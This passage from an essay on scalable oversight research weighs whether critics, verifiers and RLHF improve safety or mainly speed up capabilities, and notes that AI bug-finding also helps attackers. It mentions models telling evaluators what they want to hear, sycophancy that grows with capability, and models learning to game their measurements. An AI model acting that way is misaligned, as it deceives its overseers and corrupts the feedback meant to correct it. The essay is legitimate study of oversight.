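The criticism does apply to studies that report only how well the finished model performs. Ren and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for giving feedback on a model's reasoning steps and for improving results in mathematics. Many of the verifiers developed in 2024 and 2025 fit that description.

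The sycophancy result supports the view that this research could improve safety in ways that greater capability alone doesn't. More capable models were more sycophantic, so the fault doesn't go away as models improve, and human raters can reinforce it. Oversight researchers could demonstrate a separate safety gain by showing that raters with a critic train a less sycophantic model.

### The case that oversight is necessary

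In 2022, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out the main defence in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*. They expected models to take on tasks that people struggle to judge, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and warned that models might then learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. On this view, developers will train strong models on some signal anyway, so researchers should make that signal as accurate as they can.

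In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike also wrote that the plan only required OpenAI to align a system capable enough to make more alignment progress than people could. *Our approach to alignment research* adds that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with AI help. Critics were therefore supposed to help people check the alignment research that later AI systems would produce. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, though pessimistic about the field in general, describes this family of methods as probably the closest thing to a plausible plan.

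Christiano also argued that researchers had a practical reason to get RLHF working first, because debate and recursive reward modeling can't be tested without a model that learns from an expensive judge. He conceded that his timing had been poor. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger, and researchers could have worked on something else until those existed. He rejected the idea that any improvement to RLHF counts as alignment work, and said researchers should explain in each case how their work addresses a real failure.

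Some of the disagreement is about what to call the same result. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike asked how developers could get the most out of a model's abilities on tasks without a single clear answer, and named scalable oversight as one approach. Christiano hoped for methods that would train AI systems to give more correct answers where people can't easily judge them. DeepSeek did this in 2025 with its proof-writing model, which was plainly a gain in capability. A defender can accurately call the result alignment, because the model now produces valid proofs where it used to produce merely convincing ones, and a critic can just as accurately point out that the company also ended up with a model that was better at mathematics.

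The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* similarly argues that alignment research does less to prevent human extinction than to help companies make products that customers will buy. OpenAI's own post gives this some support, since it cites customers' preference for InstructGPT over models without RLHF as a sign of progress. That preference shows that people found the model more useful, but it is little evidence of whether they could catch its subtle errors.

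A harder objection is that the method seems circular. If a system is safe because a trustworthy assistant helped people judge it, someone first has to build that assistant. *Our approach to alignment research* lists a version of this problem among its limitations, that the least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it isn't aligned. In 2018, researchers proposed starting with tasks that people can judge alone, but researchers haven't shown that trust carries over from each assistant to the next.

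Some critics of scalable oversight would therefore restrict AI to work that people can check unaided. The usual reply is that the danger comes from building very capable models at all, and that if developers keep building them but use only feedback from measurable results, the models will learn to influence the measurements. On this view, limiting the size of models would be a better rule than limiting how people supervise them. But the case for oversight research then depends on companies continuing to build larger models.

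### Whether companies would have built verifiers anyway

If companies would have built critics and verifiers without any safety research, that research can't have sped up capabilities much. The relevant evidence is shared ideas, shared people, and statements that one project influenced another. Only the statements come close to showing that one project caused another's results, and even then those results might have come about some other way.

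| Earlier work and later system | Shared idea | Shared people | Stated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF research of 2017 → InstructGPT | Training on human comparisons | Several, including Leike | Christiano describes how the team put its results into production |
| CriticGPT → OpenAI's Codex reviewer | Written comments on code | Maja Trębacz | Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT "shaped our methods" |
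| OpenAI's summary critic → DeepSeek's meta-verifier | A model that judges critiques | Different companies | DeepSeek's paper doesn't cite OpenAI's critic studies |
| Prover-verifier games → OpenAI's reported "universal verifier" | A model that checks answers | Both from OpenAI | None in the published accounts |

RLHF has the clearest record. Christiano recalls that after his team's second paper on language models, the method seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to products, and this group became a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike took over the remaining group. Long Ouyang, Jeffrey Wu and Leike co-wrote both the 2022 InstructGPT paper and the paper on the summary critic, so some of the same people were working on the product and on oversight that year.

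Christiano was nevertheless sure that someone would have adopted RLHF eventually. He expected that Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have adopted it or something equally good. Habryka didn't find this persuasive, because Schulman had safety motives too and might have avoided work that he thought would help companies commercially. As evidence, Habryka wanted examples of RLHF at organisations with no connection to Christiano's circle, and he discounted Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

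Verifiers pass that test better than RLHF did in early 2023. Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Moonshot all trained models to judge answers in writing, and they had a strong reason to, since many valuable tasks have no automatic score to train on. Automated code review also has roots outside safety research. McAleese and colleagues cite studies from 2018 and 2022 that used machine learning to review human-written code in order to improve it. The 2018 study appeared before anyone had trained a language model to write critiques for oversight.

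This makes it likely that companies would have built verifiers anyway, though perhaps somewhat later. It doesn't prove that they invented them independently, because the oversight proposals of 2018 and OpenAI's 2022 study were public, and researchers can absorb an idea without citing its source.

The Codex reviewer's developers do acknowledge the influence of oversight research. They trained OpenAI's coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to review code as a separate task, so that research did influence the training of commercial models. Trębacz and colleagues report that this training improved the models' reviews, but not whether it improved the code they write. They also distinguish the reviewer from the automated checks that score code during training, so their post doesn't connect CriticGPT with those checks.

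Safety research also benefited from product work. CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT. McAleese et al. thank colleagues for "a tremendous post-training stack", the software that OpenAI uses to turn a pre-trained model into an assistant. The oversight team could build its critic quickly because OpenAI had already built these tools for its products.

The argument that someone else would have done the work anyway also weakens the case for doing it. If companies need verifiers for their own reasons, safety researchers who build them do little to speed up capabilities but also little to improve safety, and might do more good on problems that companies neglect. Christiano answered that building a method early lets researchers start sooner on its successor, and can lead companies to adopt a cleaner version than they would have chosen themselves. The Codex reviewer partly supports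 his answer, because its developers used what they had learned from CriticGPT to cut false alarms. But the result was a tool for programmers, not the help for raters that OpenAI had announced.

### Bug-finding for attackers

Finding bugs helps both defenders and attackers. CriticGPT's comment on the `/safedir` program would help a rater reject the code, but it would also help an intruder get around the check. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues judged that CriticGPT wasn't good enough at finding bugs to change the cybersecurity landscape.

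That judgment was reasonable for a model that read one short program and couldn't look through a project. Both limits have since disappeared. The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in 2025 searches whole repositories and runs code to check possible bugs, which an attacker also has to do. An attacker can also tolerate more false alarms than a programmer. Suppose an automatic test takes one minute, a working break-in is worth 1,000 minutes, and a false alarm wastes only the minute spent testing it. By the rule that Trębacz and colleagues use for comments, a report is then worth checking if it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct.

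In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which ranks above High in the company's framework for dangerous capabilities (*Path to Astra*). Astra is a large advance on the critics of 2024, which found bugs in a few dozen lines of code, but the two differ in much more than bug-finding. To attack a well-defended system, a model also has to turn a flaw into a working exploit and carry out a long series of steps without being stopped.

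The documented connection between critic research and OpenAI's coding models extends as far as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in late 2025. Any contribution to Astra's cyber abilities is an inference, because Trębacz and colleagues published their post nine months before Astra came out and don't report how review training affected a model's skill at attacking software.

If the rough estimate in the CriticGPT study is right, an ordinary model with about 30 times GPT-4's pre-training compute would have matched the critic at finding planted bugs. Critic training would then have produced a large gain in this one skill sooner, but bigger models would have reached the same level without it.
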